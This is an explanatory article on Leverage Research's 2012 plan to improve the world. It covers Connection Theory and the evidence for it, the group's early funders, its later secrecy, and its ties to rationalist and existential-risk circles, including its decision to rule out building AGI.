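# Leverage Research's plan to improve the world and its existential-risk ambitions

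## What was Leverage Research when it published its plan?

Leverage Research is a non-profit research institute in the United States that the philosopher Geoff Anders founded in 2011. Around January 2012, the group published a plan for improving the world on its website, as a flowchart with accompanying text. The chart began with a new theory of psychology and ended with the removal of scarcity, disease and threats of global catastrophe. The plan's first readers were mostly people who worried about human extinction and the future of artificial intelligence, and many of them found it grandiose. Anders dissolved the research collaboration behind the plan in June 2019, but a much smaller institute continues under the same name.

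Leverage was about a year old when the plan appeared. In a draft history of itself, Leverage Research (2023) dates the project from January 1, 2011. The writer Lydia Laurenson reports in *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0* (July 2026) that the group incorporated in 2012. The plan may therefore have gone online before Leverage was a legal entity. Anders and his first colleagues had considered calling the group the World Improvement Network, or WIN.

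Anders had the outline of such a project in mind well before he had an organisation. He studied philosophy at Penn and took a doctorate at Rutgers, and he told Laurenson in 2024 that as a teenager he had planned the course of his life. He would work out philosophy first, then the psychology of individuals, then groups and whole societies, and would use what he had learned to choose interventions and equip teams to carry them out. By 2008 he had a first version of Connection Theory, the theory of belief and action that the plan would rely on. Larissa MacFarquhar's book about altruists, *Strangers Drowning* (2015), describes the same ambition. In the passage Laurenson quotes, Anders intends to build a moral theory and a theory of the mind from scratch, with the ultimate aim of an ideal world. Anders says that the book contains errors and that its portrait of him feels like a caricature.

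In January 2012 Anders wrote on the web forum LessWrong that Leverage had more than twenty members. He did not say how many were paid, and the number was probably small. Laurenson describes a handful of loyal employees and no funding when Anders first sought money. Nevin Freeman, the fifth employee, had been giving Anders part of his pay before he joined. There is also some reason to treat Leverage's headcounts with care. A pseudonymous critic, throwaway (2018), in *Leverage Research*, alleged that its leaders had repeatedly overstated the rate of staff growth by more than double in private conversation, but cited no evidence and did not say which years the allegation covered.

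The group lived and worked together in a New York brownstone before moving to Oakland, California. Freeman recalls that it attracted people who had little faith in existing institutions and wanted to build something better. Another early member, Oliver Carefull, joined to work on "collective intelligence". The members did not share a doctrine. In January 2012, Anders guessed that only two or three of them agreed with his views on scientific and philosophical method, and he asked outsiders to picture many parallel efforts with a single goal. The plan was Leverage's public statement of that goal, but the twenty members were not necessarily all convinced of every box in it.

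### The plan's first readers

The rationalists are a community that grew up around LessWrong, a forum where people discuss how to reason well, including how to weigh evidence, notice their own biases and change their minds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, was its central figure, and many readers came to share his worry that advanced AI could be dangerous. Large practical ambitions were not unusual there. The LessWrong post *How to Save the World*, for instance, reviews past attempts to end war, poverty and disease, finds the record poor, and then discusses how readers might make their own attempt. Leverage drew many of its members from LessWrong. Freeman had been studying transport engineering in order to work on climate change when an article on an environmental website led him to the forum.

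The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was a non-profit that worked on the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky was its leading researcher. Its head, Luke Muehlhauser, posted Anders's introduction to Leverage on LessWrong at Anders's request, and noted that several friends of the institute had joined Leverage and that the two groups had overlapping goals. He welcomed Leverage but wrote that he, and probably many other readers, had concerns about its methods, and he advised Anders to answer them early and in public. Leverage Research attributes its later conflict with the rationalists mainly to competition for funders, and cites as one example $8,000 that it raised in 2013 from a donor to the institute.

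The institute's main concern was existential risk. This is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people would be a global catastrophe, but it would be existential only if humanity could never regain what it had lost. People who care about future generations often put existential risks ahead of other problems, because extinction would also prevent every life that might have followed.

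Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good. In 2011 their movement was so new that, as Laurenson notes, many participants did not yet use the name. It was also small. In February 2012 the charity evaluator GiveWell (2012) hoped to have at least eight full-time employees by December, so a group with more than twenty members, paid or not, was sizeable by comparison. That June, *Strategic/Effective Altruism Network* (WeAreNow, 2012) announced a nationwide network of college groups devoted to creating the best world possible. The announcement described 80,000 Hours, which advises on careers, and Giving What We Can, which promotes effective philanthropy, as similar groups with narrower aims.

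Leverage helped build the effective altruism movement. It employed many effective altruists, ran the movement's summits in 2013 and 2014, and founded THINK, which Anders calls the movement's first network of student groups. He wrote in 2018 that Leverage was "EA-friendly" but did not consider itself an effective altruist organisation.

The three audiences overlapped heavily. The blogger Benjamin Hoffman wrote that part of the mission of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, was to bring people interested in rationality into a wider community concerned with existential risk and effective altruism. Someone reading Leverage's plan in 2012 could easily belong to all three audiences, and would already have met other proposals for saving the world.

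### The pitch and the first money

Anders made his case for funding to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early funder of effective altruist work, at the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky had co-founded with the investor Peter Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. According to Laurenson, they talked in Tallinn's New York hotel room. Anders argued that the main bottleneck on the world's most entrenched problems was a lack of insight into human behaviour, rather than a lack of money, ambition or technology. If that is right, work on any of these problems should start with a better theory of psychology, as the plan did.

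Anders also showed Tallinn a spreadsheet in which he had logged more than a hundred hours of work a week. Tallinn soon gave $100,000, and Thiel then gave hundreds of thousands more.

Anders most likely made his pitch at this meeting in October 2011, about three months before the plan went online. Laurenson places the meeting at "that year's" summit, just after a sentence that mentions both 2011 and 2012. But the hotel room was in New York, where the summit met in October 2011, and the October 2012 summit was in San Francisco. If the 2011 date is right, a wealthy funder had heard the central thesis before the public saw the flowchart. It is less certain whether the money had arrived by then, because Laurenson doesn't date the payments. Leverage Research says that a small number of technology entrepreneurs were its main supporters from 2012 to 2019, which would fit a first payment around the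 start of 2012.

The account of the conversation probably comes only from Anders's side. Thiel and every other Leverage funder Laurenson contacted declined to comment.

### What survives of the plan

In January 2012 Leverage was more open than in later years. Muehlhauser praised the number of documents it produced for the public, and Anders promised many more. According to Leverage Research, the group decided in April to conduct some of its research in partial secrecy, partly out of concern that others might misuse the results. Anders later explained the silence more simply, saying that Leverage had tried harder to engage the public in 2011 and 2012, people had not understood it, and he had decided to concentrate on research.

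The early web pages then became harder to find. Leverage redesigned its site in 2013 and in the process took down the paper that presented its evidence for Connection Theory. In June 2016 the woman who ran its operations asked the Internet Archive, which keeps old copies of web pages, to exclude the entire site. She later said she wanted people to focus on the newer content. In August 2018 a commenter replying to throwaway reported that links to archived copies of Leverage's old documents no longer worked, and thought the missing material reflected badly on Leverage.

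The timing somewhat supports the milder explanation, because the request came more than four years after the plan and after Leverage had replaced the site. The motive makes no difference to anyone trying to check what the plan said.

Some material remained available. The same commenter pointed to a 2013 snapshot of the website, a version of the plan and an early paper on Connection Theory. That version of the plan may or may not match the one readers saw in January 2012. A separate archiving service also has captures of the site from 2013 and 2018.

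The plan's first critics are the most useful sources for its contents. LessWrong readers copied out several of its boxes while arguing about them, including one in which benevolent people gain enough power "to be able to stably guide the world". Other parts are available only in paraphrase. The often repeated list of final aims, which covers harmful governments, global catastrophic threats, scarcity and disease, is a hostile reader's summary and may not follow Leverage's wording. The backup plan is known from a few readers' remarks and a sentence from Anders, who said it was for the case in which Leverage could not figure out much about how the mind works.

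Quotations from the flowchart and the backup plan are therefore secondhand fragments. The evidence for the January 2012 introduction is Muehlhauser's note and the long discussion with Anders, not the body of the introduction. With only these sources, it is safer to say what the plan contained than what it left out.

A diagram that Anders showed Laurenson in 2024 cannot fill the gap, because it depicts the life plan he had in his teens. It has about ten boxes and runs from "Answer all philosophical questions" to "Improve the world as much as possible". Leverage's own history is also limited, because it is a draft that staff partly pieced together from notes, interviews and memory. They list uneven documentation among the mistakes of the early years. In 2021, Hesketh-Rowe wrote *Updates from Leverage Research* to the rationalists on the institute's behalf, still trying to remedy what she called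 a substantial lack of information.

### How far to trust Laurenson's history

Laurenson's history is the fullest source on the founding and the first funders, but its reliability is disputed. She wrote it under contract to *New York Magazine*, then withdrew it and published it herself. She says professional magazine fact-checkers checked the text. She interviewed Anders on the record, along with Freeman and other former members. She discloses that one of her major sources is a close friend and that she went to parties with Leverage staff. She also thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund for a grant.

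The main criticism of her concerns that grant. In *Crying Through the Walls*, David Z. Morris puts it at $35,000, several times what he thinks the magazine would have paid. He points out that Tallinn backs the fund, so one of Leverage's first donors helped pay for the history of Leverage, which Morris calls "paid propaganda". The fund has also supported Leverage directly, with $80,000 in grants by June 2022, according to the EA Forum.

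The conflict of interest is real, but the fund was not simply a friend of Leverage. Leverage Research complains that in 2021 a person centrally involved in running the fund attacked its reputation and wanted other donors to stay away. Laurenson's account doesn't read as an advertisement either, since she reports screaming and hysterical crying during the psychology work and lasting harm to people who took part. Morris himself relies on her for what he calls important new information. His stronger complaint is about her framing, which he thinks takes Leverage's sense of its own importance largely at face value. That is a reason to discount her account of how promising the early project seemed.

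A more ordinary problem with the account of 2011 and 2012 is memory, since Anders was describing the events to Laurenson about twelve years later. At least one detail from the early years is also imprecise. Laurenson writes that Leverage created the conference EA Global in 2013, whereas Anders says that it ran an event called the EA Summit, which another organisation later took over and renamed. Errors this small do not undermine Laurenson's account of who founded Leverage or who paid for it, but they matter for her account of a private conversation in a hotel room, because fact-checkers had little to compare with Anders's recollection.

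## How was the plan supposed to work?

In 2024, Anders showed Laurenson a chart of his teenage life plan, which has a similar logic to the 2012 flowchart. It starts with answering all philosophical questions and ends with improving the world. In between, Anders meant to learn how society works, find a way to reach the best one and gather enough resources to act. He told Laurenson that stories of Lenin and Gandhi had inspired him, but that most revolutions were bloody and some failed. He concluded that he had to learn much more about the world before he tried to change it. He also drew on Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation*, in which a mathematician predicts the fall of a galactic empire and forms a secret society of scientists to shorten the dark age that will follow.

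Anders already had a plan in flowchart form at about the time Leverage began. An early collaborator recalls in *What would it look like if we were winning?* that Anders recruited people basically by impressing "The Plan" upon them. The two men had arranged to talk for an hour but talked for three, and the collaborator decided to give the project at least 15 hours a week. He still thinks a flowchart is the best form for such a plan, because it can show parallel work and prepare people for more than one outcome. One commenter replied that the essay's main evidence for the value of Anders's plan was that it had persuaded people to join him.

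### From a theory of mind to a better world

The main route in the 2012 plan started with psychology. Leverage would work out why people believe and act as they do, with Connection Theory as its current best candidate for an explanation. It would then use this knowledge to design "beneficial contagious ideologies", sets of beliefs that spread from person to person and lead their holders to do good. If these spread far enough, there would be "an enormous number of actively and stably benevolent people", who would coordinate and seek and gain enough power to guide the world. They would use that power to eliminate scarcity, disease, harmful governments and threats of global catastrophe. Another box that a reader copied out gives the aim more generally, as enabling all people to reach their ultimate goals to the extent that this harms nobody else.

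The surviving fragments do not explain why a theory of psychology would make it possible to design an ideology. The most natural explanation is Connection Theory's claim that people hold on to beliefs they need in order to think they will get what they most want. An ideology that offered people a believable way to get those things might therefore spread easily and be hard to dislodge. The word "stably" matters because the plan would have been dangerous if its benevolent people had stopped being benevolent once in power.

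One LessWrong reader doubted that an ideology would stay beneficial as it spread. He cited Christianity, which he thought began as an attempt at a beneficial contagious ideology and soon became more contagious and less beneficial. His history is crude, but the problem is real. When millions of people pass on a set of beliefs, they also change it, and the versions that spread best may not do the most good. Leverage would have needed to understand how beliefs change across a whole population, but Connection Theory is about one person at a time.

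The flowchart also had less dramatic routes. A reader who worked through the whole chart summarised it as a plan to spend decades developing a particularly powerful way to understand people, then use it to do as much good as possible. Leverage might act like a grant-maker that really understood who deserved the money, or like a think tank that knew which messages people would remember. Neither would require huge numbers of converts or control of governments. The reader thought the plan made sense "if you sort of squint your eyes", but saw a problem with the timing. Leverage would have to reach its new understanding well before anyone else, because it would then need perhaps five years to gather donors and prestige.

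Much less is known about the backup plan, which Leverage would have turned to if its study of the mind failed. One reader complained that both plans contained instructions of the form "Study field X and extract all useful information", and said it was hard to call this anything but hubris. If he described them fairly, the backup plan probably relied more on existing knowledge from other fields, but his brief remark doesn't explain how Leverage meant to use that knowledge.

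The same reader joked that the plan went from growing the organisation to "???" to solving the world's problems. Anders replied that Leverage had tried to fill in that step quite a bit, and he asked for suggestions, especially where the connection between steps was "the most tenuous". The reader was unconvinced and thought Leverage should find out whether Connection Theory worked at all before it drew boxes about designing optimal societies.

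### What Connection Theory claimed

Connection Theory holds that each person has a few intrinsic goods, things they want for their own sake. By September 2012, the intrinsic goods Leverage's researchers had found were mostly relationships with particular people, membership of a group, social acceptance and pleasure. Some people also had an ideal state of the world, such as world peace, as an intrinsic good. The researchers suspected that a more skilled investigator would find something more basic beneath some of these goods.

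The theory's central claim about belief is that people always believe that all of their intrinsic goods will be achieved. Leverage's website called this "an inviolable law of the mind". According to the theory, the need to keep believing this is the only source of irrationality, and people otherwise form the most reasonable beliefs they can from the evidence they meet. Leverage called this way of forming beliefs "elegant updating" but never defined the term precisely. One criterion was that a new belief should disturb a person's existing beliefs as little as possible, so two people could reasonably reach different views from the same evidence.

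The claim about action is that everything a person does is part of an implicit plan to achieve all of their intrinsic goods. On this view, a person can postpone one good to pursue another, but can never give one up permanently.

According to the theory, if a man holds a false belief because he needs it to think people will accept him, arguing with him is unlikely to work. He needs to see another way of being accepted before he can change his mind. Several LessWrong readers found this part of the theory sensible, and one compared it to the familiar advice to leave people a line of retreat.

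The law about belief is much harder to accept. Another reader pointed out that many people expect to die without an afterlife and wish there were one. Yudkowsky thought he might have made a similar objection to Anders, that a mother can believe her child has cancer, though he warned that he remembered the conversation poorly. A defender of the theory could answer that the mother expects a cure, or that endless life is not one of the unbeliever's intrinsic goods. But these answers only help if there is a way to identify a person's intrinsic goods without inferring them from what the person believes and does.

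Charting was supposed to provide this. The charter, usually with the person's help, drew boxes and arrows linking the person's actions to intermediate goals, and those goals to intrinsic goods. A full chart also included "modes", different attitudes to life that particular events can trigger. One critic said the process took twelve hours. The result looked rather like Leverage's plan for the world, which also ran through intermediate goals to an ultimate one.

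Anders used an example chart to explain how someone could test Connection Theory. The man in the chart sometimes plays video games while trying to improve and sometimes plays without trying to improve. He also wants to be cool, and the chart presumably connected playing without trying to improve to that wish. Anders predicted that the man would stop playing this way if he came to believe that he stably had the ability to be cool, as he understood it. To test this, the man would follow recommendations designed to make him cooler. If he then reported both that he stably had the ability and that he still played without trying to improve, the theory would be false.

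This is a real prediction, and it depends on the theory's claim that every action serves some intrinsic good. If the prediction fails, though, a supporter could easily rescue the theory by saying that the chart was wrong and the man had been playing for some other reason. When a reader raised this worry, Anders replied that almost any theory can survive awkward results if its supporters keep adding assumptions, and that people should drop it once the additions make it less elegant than the alternatives. He said that in practice Leverage had not often needed to change its view of anyone's intrinsic goods, and that it would be "a serious warning sign" if it did. That is a fair standard, but to apply it an outsider would need to see the charts before the tests and count the revisions afterwards, and Anders gave no figures.

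### How much rested on the theory

Anders said that the plan did not depend on Connection Theory, though readers of the website could easily have thought that it did. "I believe it is false; my concern is with how useful it is," he wrote in January 2012. One reader told him that this sounded very different from the opening of Leverage's own page on the theory. Other members believed that the theory was true, or useful only in some contexts, or not worth examining. Anders estimated that about 15% of Leverage's effort at the time went directly into the theory, which he called one of seven main projects. He thought it drew so much attention partly because it was one of the better-developed parts of the website.

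He also called the theory "inessential" to the plan, because Leverage could look for new psychological tools if it failed. This is consistent with the flowchart, as far as anyone can now reconstruct it. The main route needed a much better understanding of the mind than anyone had, but that understanding did not have to come from Connection Theory. The 15% figure doesn't show how much the plan depended on the theory, however, since a large plan can depend on a small project. Anders agreed that a superior understanding of the mind was an important part of the plan and that Connection Theory was the main theory Leverage was looking at. If the theory failed, Leverage would have to find a replacement before continuing along the main route, or turn to the backup plan.

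The theory also left out emotions. Anders said that everyone at Leverage used something else when emotions were involved. But Emily Crotteau, who joined in 2015, told Laurenson that emotion was "taboo as a technical concept" because it wasn't included in Connection Theory. Practice may have changed between 2012 and 2015. The omission was a large gap in a theory that Leverage hoped to use to design ideologies, since people take up and abandon causes partly because of their feelings.

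### The evidence for and against it

When Muehlhauser introduced Leverage to LessWrong, he asked about the foundations of Connection Theory, writing that Anders's work cited almost no cognitive science and seemed to rest on folk psychology, philosophical considerations and personal anecdote. Anders answered that he had used the theory to predict a number of unlikely things and that the predictions appeared to have come true at a very high rate, though he accepted that he might have made mistakes in collecting or assessing the evidence. He also offered himself as an example, saying he had worked more than 13 hours a day for over two years, with only occasional days off. He attributed this to the theory and expected Leverage to replicate it in others. A reader replied that people often invent self-help techniques that work for themselves but much less well for anyone else.

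In September 2012 a psychology undergraduate published a critique of the theory on LessWrong that included a close reading of the paper setting out Leverage's evidence. The best evidence in the paper was a set of "recommendation tests". Anders had charted himself and a friend, and from the charts had derived 60 predictions of the form "if this person does these things, they will change in this way". Of the 22 he had tested, 16 came true, five were too difficult to confirm, and one was false, which he attributed to an error in the chart.

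Of the 17 predictions with a clear result, 16 succeeded. The critic who asked why anyone should be impressed by 16 successes out of 60 was a little unfair, because that count treats untested predictions as failures. The test had two more serious problems. Anders invented the theory, drew both charts, made the predictions and was one of the two subjects. There was also no comparison, so there is no way to tell how many of the 16 a sensible friend would have got right without a chart. Anders also blamed the one clear failure on the chart, and that kind of explanation makes the theory hard to refute.

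The other evidence was weaker. Anders had charted seven people and reported that he could always explain their beliefs, either as reasonable responses to evidence or as beliefs they needed in order to expect their intrinsic goods. The paper called this a moderate amount of evidence. But someone free to choose between these two explanations could account for almost any belief, and the paper did not list the beliefs. It also mentioned results from everyday life and practical use, explanations of social phenomena and philosophical arguments, but gave very little detail.

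When Yudkowsky asked for a bold prediction that had come true, Anders described one about himself. For at least two years he had spent one to three hours a day reading internet news sites. He predicted from his first chart that he would stop if he found another way to learn about the world that did not interfere with his other intrinsic goods, such as social acceptance and his relationships with his family. He made the change in January 2009 and stopped. Anders thought cognitive scientists and good psychologists would have predicted no change, but he admitted that willpower could also explain the result. A commenter who coached people for a living disagreed about the psychologists, pointing out that old books on hypnotism already advised finding what a person gains from a bad habit and supplying it another way.

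The same commenter's more important point was that a detailed model of one person will usually predict that person better than a general model of humanity, whatever theory the modeller started from. Charting could therefore be useful even if Connection Theory was false. Another critic thought Leverage should keep the charting, which he considered a thorough way of clarifying goals, and replace the theory with mainstream psychology. Anders could have accepted much of this, since he claimed only that the theory was useful. But the plan required Leverage to understand minds in general, and a good interview technique would not provide that understanding.

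Leverage's main researcher on Connection Theory replied to the September critique and conceded most of it. The existing documents "do not make a persuasive case", the researcher wrote, and their evidence came from preliminary work that Anders had done alone. The real research programme had not yet begun. It would start with a better way of testing the theory and some preliminary experiments. If those went well, Leverage would train people until they could reliably produce the same charts and predictions from the same data, and then begin large-scale testing. This programme would have answered many of the objections, but about eight months after the plan went online, Leverage had not started serious tests of the theory that its main route started from.

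The researcher disputed the claim that the theory conflicted with established science. The critic had cited scope insensitivity, the finding that people will pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. The researcher replied that Connection Theory can easily explain this: few people have the survival of birds among their intrinsic goods, so they probably donate for social acceptance, and saving a few birds brings about as much approval as saving many. The explanation is plausible, but the researcher produced it after the fact and said that the theory allowed others. When the critic pointed out that brain damage can change beliefs, the researcher answered that the theory contained no claims about the brain and that it would be easy to write a version that allowed for such changes.

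The criticism became harsher in 2014. In *Connection Theory Has Less Than No Evidence*, the pseudonymous WilliamJames (2014) reported that people from Leverage often claimed at parties to have pretty much solved psychology. He complained that Leverage had never published the theory for outside scrutiny, that it cited no references and that it consisted entirely of poorly conducted case studies. He also relayed an argument from another critic, Alyssa Vance, that the researchers had come up with the successful predictions case by case, with little or no input from Connection Theory. If she was right, even a perfect record would be no evidence for the theory. Her argument fits the news-site prediction well, because common sense would have been enough to make it. It fits the video-game prediction less well, because without the theory there is little reason to expect a man to stop playing idly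 once he feels able to be cool.

Several commenters thought that *Connection Theory Has Less Than No Evidence* was more of an attack than an argument, and that it added little to the 2012 critique. One of them, who was also very sceptical of the theory, objected that all of the online material about it was quite dated. In a note written by January 2012, Leverage had itself described the document's sections on evidence as "somewhat dated" and said it had since gathered significantly more. That is hard to reconcile with the researcher's statement, months later, that the research programme had not begun. The extra evidence may have been more of the informal charting that the critics already distrusted.

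Most of the later evidence that Leverage members describe is about charting. Freeman told Laurenson that he and a colleague had used it to trace his discomfort around strangers to beliefs about which people society considers creepy. He said his beliefs changed during the conversation, he felt waves of relaxation, and he was noticeably less anxious in public afterwards. Another researcher charted her beliefs about her cluster headaches in 2016, and said in 2024 that they were much better and that she no longer lost whole days to them. But some sessions brought on shaking that could last for hours, which would have been a serious drawback in any method that Leverage hoped to use on large numbers of people.

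Anders argued that such results could be taken seriously without controlled trials. According to Laurenson, he told Tyler Alterman, a former cognitive science researcher who later joined Leverage, that if Alterman took a pill and floated off the ground for five minutes, then took a second pill and floated again, he would hardly need a randomised experiment to conclude that the pills worked. This reasoning holds for floating because people never float by themselves, but headaches come and go, anxiety often eases after a long talk with an attentive friend, and people sometimes give up bad habits. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from charting, let alone from Connection Theory.

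In 2019, Leverage's staff described the theory more modestly, saying they had seen it as a research framework worth investigating, not a literal account of the mind. They agreed that the published evidence had not justified believing the theory, but argued that this was no reason to abandon the research. They said its ideas had eventually helped Leverage make "some basic predictions about individual and group behaviour" and help individuals improve themselves. Even if that is true, Leverage would have needed to know far more to design an ideology that would make an enormous number of people benevolent and keep them that way.

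## What did the plan have to do with existential risk and AI?

One of the plan's final aims was for its benevolent people to prevent catastrophe once they had power. The surviving fragments do not name the threats or explain how anyone would remove them, and they mention no technical work on AI, pandemics or nuclear weapons. The lost parts of the flowchart may have covered some of this.

There is a reasonable case for leaving catastrophic threats until last. Many of them depend on human behaviour, and Anders thought people understood it too poorly to solve their hardest problems. For example, a nuclear war would probably start with somebody's decision, and governments racing to build a dangerous technology might all prefer to slow down if they could trust one another. A much better understanding of people could help with many such threats, including some nobody has foreseen, whereas technical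 work on one danger usually helps only with that one.

The research on people might have taken decades, and a large enough catastrophe in that time would have ended the plan. Anyone who expected dangerous AI within that time had little reason to start with psychology, unless the research was going to move very quickly.

The plan was also risky, because a group with enough power to "stably guide the world" could cause an existential catastrophe if its values were wrong. The plan's safety therefore depended on the same unproven psychology as the rest of it.

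### Ties to the Singularity Institute

Muehlhauser nevertheless saw Leverage as an ally on existential risk, writing in January 2012 that he was excited about "another organization working on (among other things) x-risk reduction". He had friends at Leverage, so his description deserves some weight. But it could equally describe a group that studied particular dangers or one that hoped to reduce risk by making people wiser.

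In October 2021, Anders told Anna Salamon, a longtime leader of the Center for Applied Rationality, that when Leverage was very small he had tried to become research director at the institute, and that he had initially wanted to merge the institute with Leverage. Salamon remembered him trying to get a job there.

Nevin Freeman, an early donor to Anders's project, moved in the opposite direction. According to Laurenson, he held a visiting fellowship at the institute, took a job at a startup and began giving half his salary to people working on AI issues. After he met Anders, he gave the money to Anders instead, and then joined Leverage.

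Leverage also introduced people to the subject. Salamon recalled that fifty or sixty people spent a week in its house for the 2013 summit, and that some who arrived sceptical about AI risk came to take it seriously. Anders vaguely remembered Leverage holding a book launch for the institute. He told Laurenson that visitors included Dario Amodei, who later founded the AI company Anthropic. Leverage had fallen out with many rationalists over donors, but Leverage Research lists the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative among its funders for 2018 to 2020.

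These contacts explain why outsiders could think Leverage was an existential-risk organisation. But they are weak evidence that it researched existential risk, since people who worry about AI also fund and visit groups that work on other things.

### Why Leverage ruled out AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. Leverage Research considered it as a research focus at some point between January 2011 and June 2014, when it was exploring many ways to improve the world and treated nothing as off limits. Leverage says it ruled out AGI, the use of drugs or brain interventions to raise intelligence, and sleep optimisation. All had looked promising at first, "especially the ones that might yield positive feedback loops". Leverage rejected AGI as too risky, intelligence-raising drugs as unlikely to work in the near term,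 and sleep optimisation as too difficult for the likely benefit.

This explanation leaves open whether "artificial general intelligence" meant building such a system, making one safe, or both. Building one is the more natural reading, because an AGI might produce a feedback loop by improving itself, while research on controlling it would not. The other rejected options were also ways of increasing ability. Leverage gave "too unlikely to work" as a separate reason, so "too risky" probably meant dangerous rather than likely to fail.

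Leverage may have included safety research in the same judgement. Someone who learns how to make an AGI safe may also learn something about how to make one. When Hesketh-Rowe joined Leverage in 2019, she described a similar worry, saying that she had looked at working on AI safety but was not convinced that she would avoid doing harm by speeding up AGI. She had also become less sure of the arguments that this was a particularly important time for such work. But she was explaining her own choice of career, at least five years after Leverage made its decision.

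Safety work seems to have remained acceptable at Leverage. Freeman told Laurenson that new recruits heard they could "figure out how to ensure artificial intelligence goes well for humanity", or work on ageing or factory farming, if they could convince Leverage that they could handle the responsibility. He was describing what individual researchers were free to do, and his recollection is undated. The simplest way to reconcile it with the decision on AGI is that Leverage chose not to try to build AGI itself, and left safety research to any member who wanted to do it.

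Leverage's explanation, "too risky", gives no date for the arrival of AGI and no probability of disaster. It comes from a draft that Leverage last updated in January 2023, and it places the decision only within a period of three and a half years, so Leverage may still have been considering AGI when the plan went online.

Leverage Research's later remarks on AI are wary but brief. In the same draft, it names AI and gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, as fields whose risks "may outweigh their promise", and it includes "preventing global disasters" in its vision for the future. But its three programmes at the time dealt with the history of science, methods of introspection, and bottlenecks in science and technology. Anders was also interviewed on the AI Tomorrow Podcast, which covers consciousness and AI ethics. The episode's description mentions his interest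 in AI's potential impact, but that doesn't establish whether he considers AI dangerous.

### The human self-improvement cycle

Leverage also hoped to start a feedback loop in people. According to Leverage Research, some of its researchers suggested this early in 2011 and again early in 2012. They would study how people think and act, and use what they learned to improve themselves. If this made them better at understanding people, they would make their next discoveries more easily and could use those to improve themselves further. They thought that with enough effort the process might become self-sustaining, and the gains might extend to other kinds of research.

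A working cycle could have given a small group with few credentials in psychology the head start the plan required. But the surviving fragments of the plan do not mention the cycle, and Leverage now calls it a "stealth attempt". The connection between the cycle and the plan is therefore an inference, although the second suggestion came at about the time the plan went online.

A loop of this kind does not necessarily lead to rapid progress. Suppose the first round made the researchers 10% better at studying people, and each later round brought half the gain of the one before. Measured against their starting ability, the gains would be 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, and the total would never reach 20%. For progress to accelerate, each round would have to bring a larger gain than the last.

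Leverage had some early evidence about a related loop, in which researchers make themselves "smarter and smarter". In *Intelligence Amplification Map* (2021), Anders describes a literature review that Leverage carried out between May and August 2011 to see whether this might be possible. The lead researcher, Joe Corabi, assessed 46 methods, including meditation, nutrition, drugs and physical brain stimulation. Where he could, he rated each from 1 to 5 for the size of its effect, the importance of that kind of effect, its probability of working, and its cost.

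Only four methods seemed likely to have notable effects, and all four were memory techniques. They included the method of loci, in which a person imagines placing items along a familiar route, and chunking, which means grouping items so that there are fewer to remember. These techniques are useful, but someone who can memorise a long list is not obviously better at inventing ways to improve the mind.

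The review discussed the same problem with Dual N-Back, a training game. The player watches squares light up while a voice reads letters, and has to notice when a square or letter matches the one a set number of steps earlier. Players get better at the game, but the review pointed out that it trains a fairly narrow range of abilities. To do what some supporters hoped, it would have to improve performance on very different tasks, and the evidence for that was unresolved. A self-improvement cycle needs the same kind of transfer, because what researchers gain from a technique has to make them better at research.

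Anders calls the review preliminary and says that in most cases nobody tested the methods. The review therefore did not rule out a feedback loop, and Leverage later looked more closely at cognitive training. But it gave little reason to expect a powerful loop soon. Any such loop would have to come from something new, such as Leverage's own psychology.

People around the Singularity Institute were already worried about a similar loop in machines. An AI able to do AI research might design a better AI, which could design a better one, until the result was far more capable than any person. Leverage made part of this comparison itself when it considered AGI alongside intelligence amplification in its search for feedback loops. Anders also raises questions about smarter researchers that apply equally well to a self-improving AI: how effective the process would be, how hard it would be to start,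 and whether the resulting researchers would act to benefit humanity. He wrote that passage for publication in 2021, so it is weaker evidence of his concerns in 2011 than the review itself, which dates from August 2011.

Leverage could plausibly have taken the idea for its cycle from the debate about AI, since Anders had tried to work at the institute and many of his recruits came from LessWrong. But this is only a guess, and the idea that better researchers could find better ways to improve researchers is simple enough to think of without considering machines.

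The human loop would also probably be slower than the AI one, because developers can copy an AI and change it directly, whereas each person has to learn a new technique through practice. Outsiders would then have more time to notice if something was going wrong. The people involved would also start with ordinary human motives, which an AI might lack. That is only limited reassurance, because people with ordinary motives have often done great harm once they had power.

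### How the cycle led to secrecy

Leverage adopted partial secrecy in April 2012, partly because a powerful cycle was possible. It says it was very uncertain how hard such a cycle would be to start and how powerful it might become. It also did not know whether there were "strategic actors" who would use new technologies to do harm. If the techniques worked and Leverage published them, someone with worse intentions might use them first. Leverage also cites the risks of psychological experimentation and the need to protect people's privacy.

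The secrecy affected daily life as well as publication. Members needed to talk freely with one another and attract recruits without letting sensitive information spread. Leverage Research admits that the resulting rules made its communication "extremely confusing", especially to the communities it recruited from. Tyler Alterman, who moved into Leverage's building in 2014, told Laurenson that the group put great effort into information security. Its members did not expect hackers at the time, but thought intelligence services might be trying to get into their systems in ten years.

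Whether this secrecy was sensible depends on how likely a powerful loop was. If a discovery has a real chance of giving its owner great power, caution is reasonable before anyone knows for certain, because nobody can take back a published technique. But Leverage had little evidence that it was close to such a discovery, and months later it had still not begun serious tests of Connection Theory. Secrecy also made it harder for outsiders to tell Leverage that its methods were not working, which was the more likely problem.

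Leverage probably had other reasons besides fear of misuse for withdrawing from public view. Anders told Salamon that criticism of its early website also played a part, and that by about 2015 only one introductory page was left. He gave this as an example of how conflict makes groups more insular.

Leverage Research says it relaxed its information policy as it understood the risks better, although some form of the policy lasted until June 2019. It now considers human self-improvement "broadly safe to explore, in part because it is so difficult". But if self-improvement is that difficult, Leverage was also unlikely to gain the early lead in understanding people that its plan required.

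## Was the plan grandiose, and what does Leverage's record show?

Readers who called the plan grandiose in January 2012 did so for several reasons. Some thought Leverage's psychology was unproven. Others thought no theory of psychology, however good, would let a small group change how the world is run.

### What the critics objected to

Mitchell Porter, a LessWrong reader, started one of the longest arguments about the plan by calling it "a secular messianism with nothing to back it up". When a commenter defended Leverage by saying that it could do without Connection Theory, Porter answered that he objected to "the whole idea of saving the world with a psychological theory", not to Connection Theory itself. He argued that hard problems overwhelm even very capable people who give their lives to them, and that general work on psychology or method could offer only marginal help.

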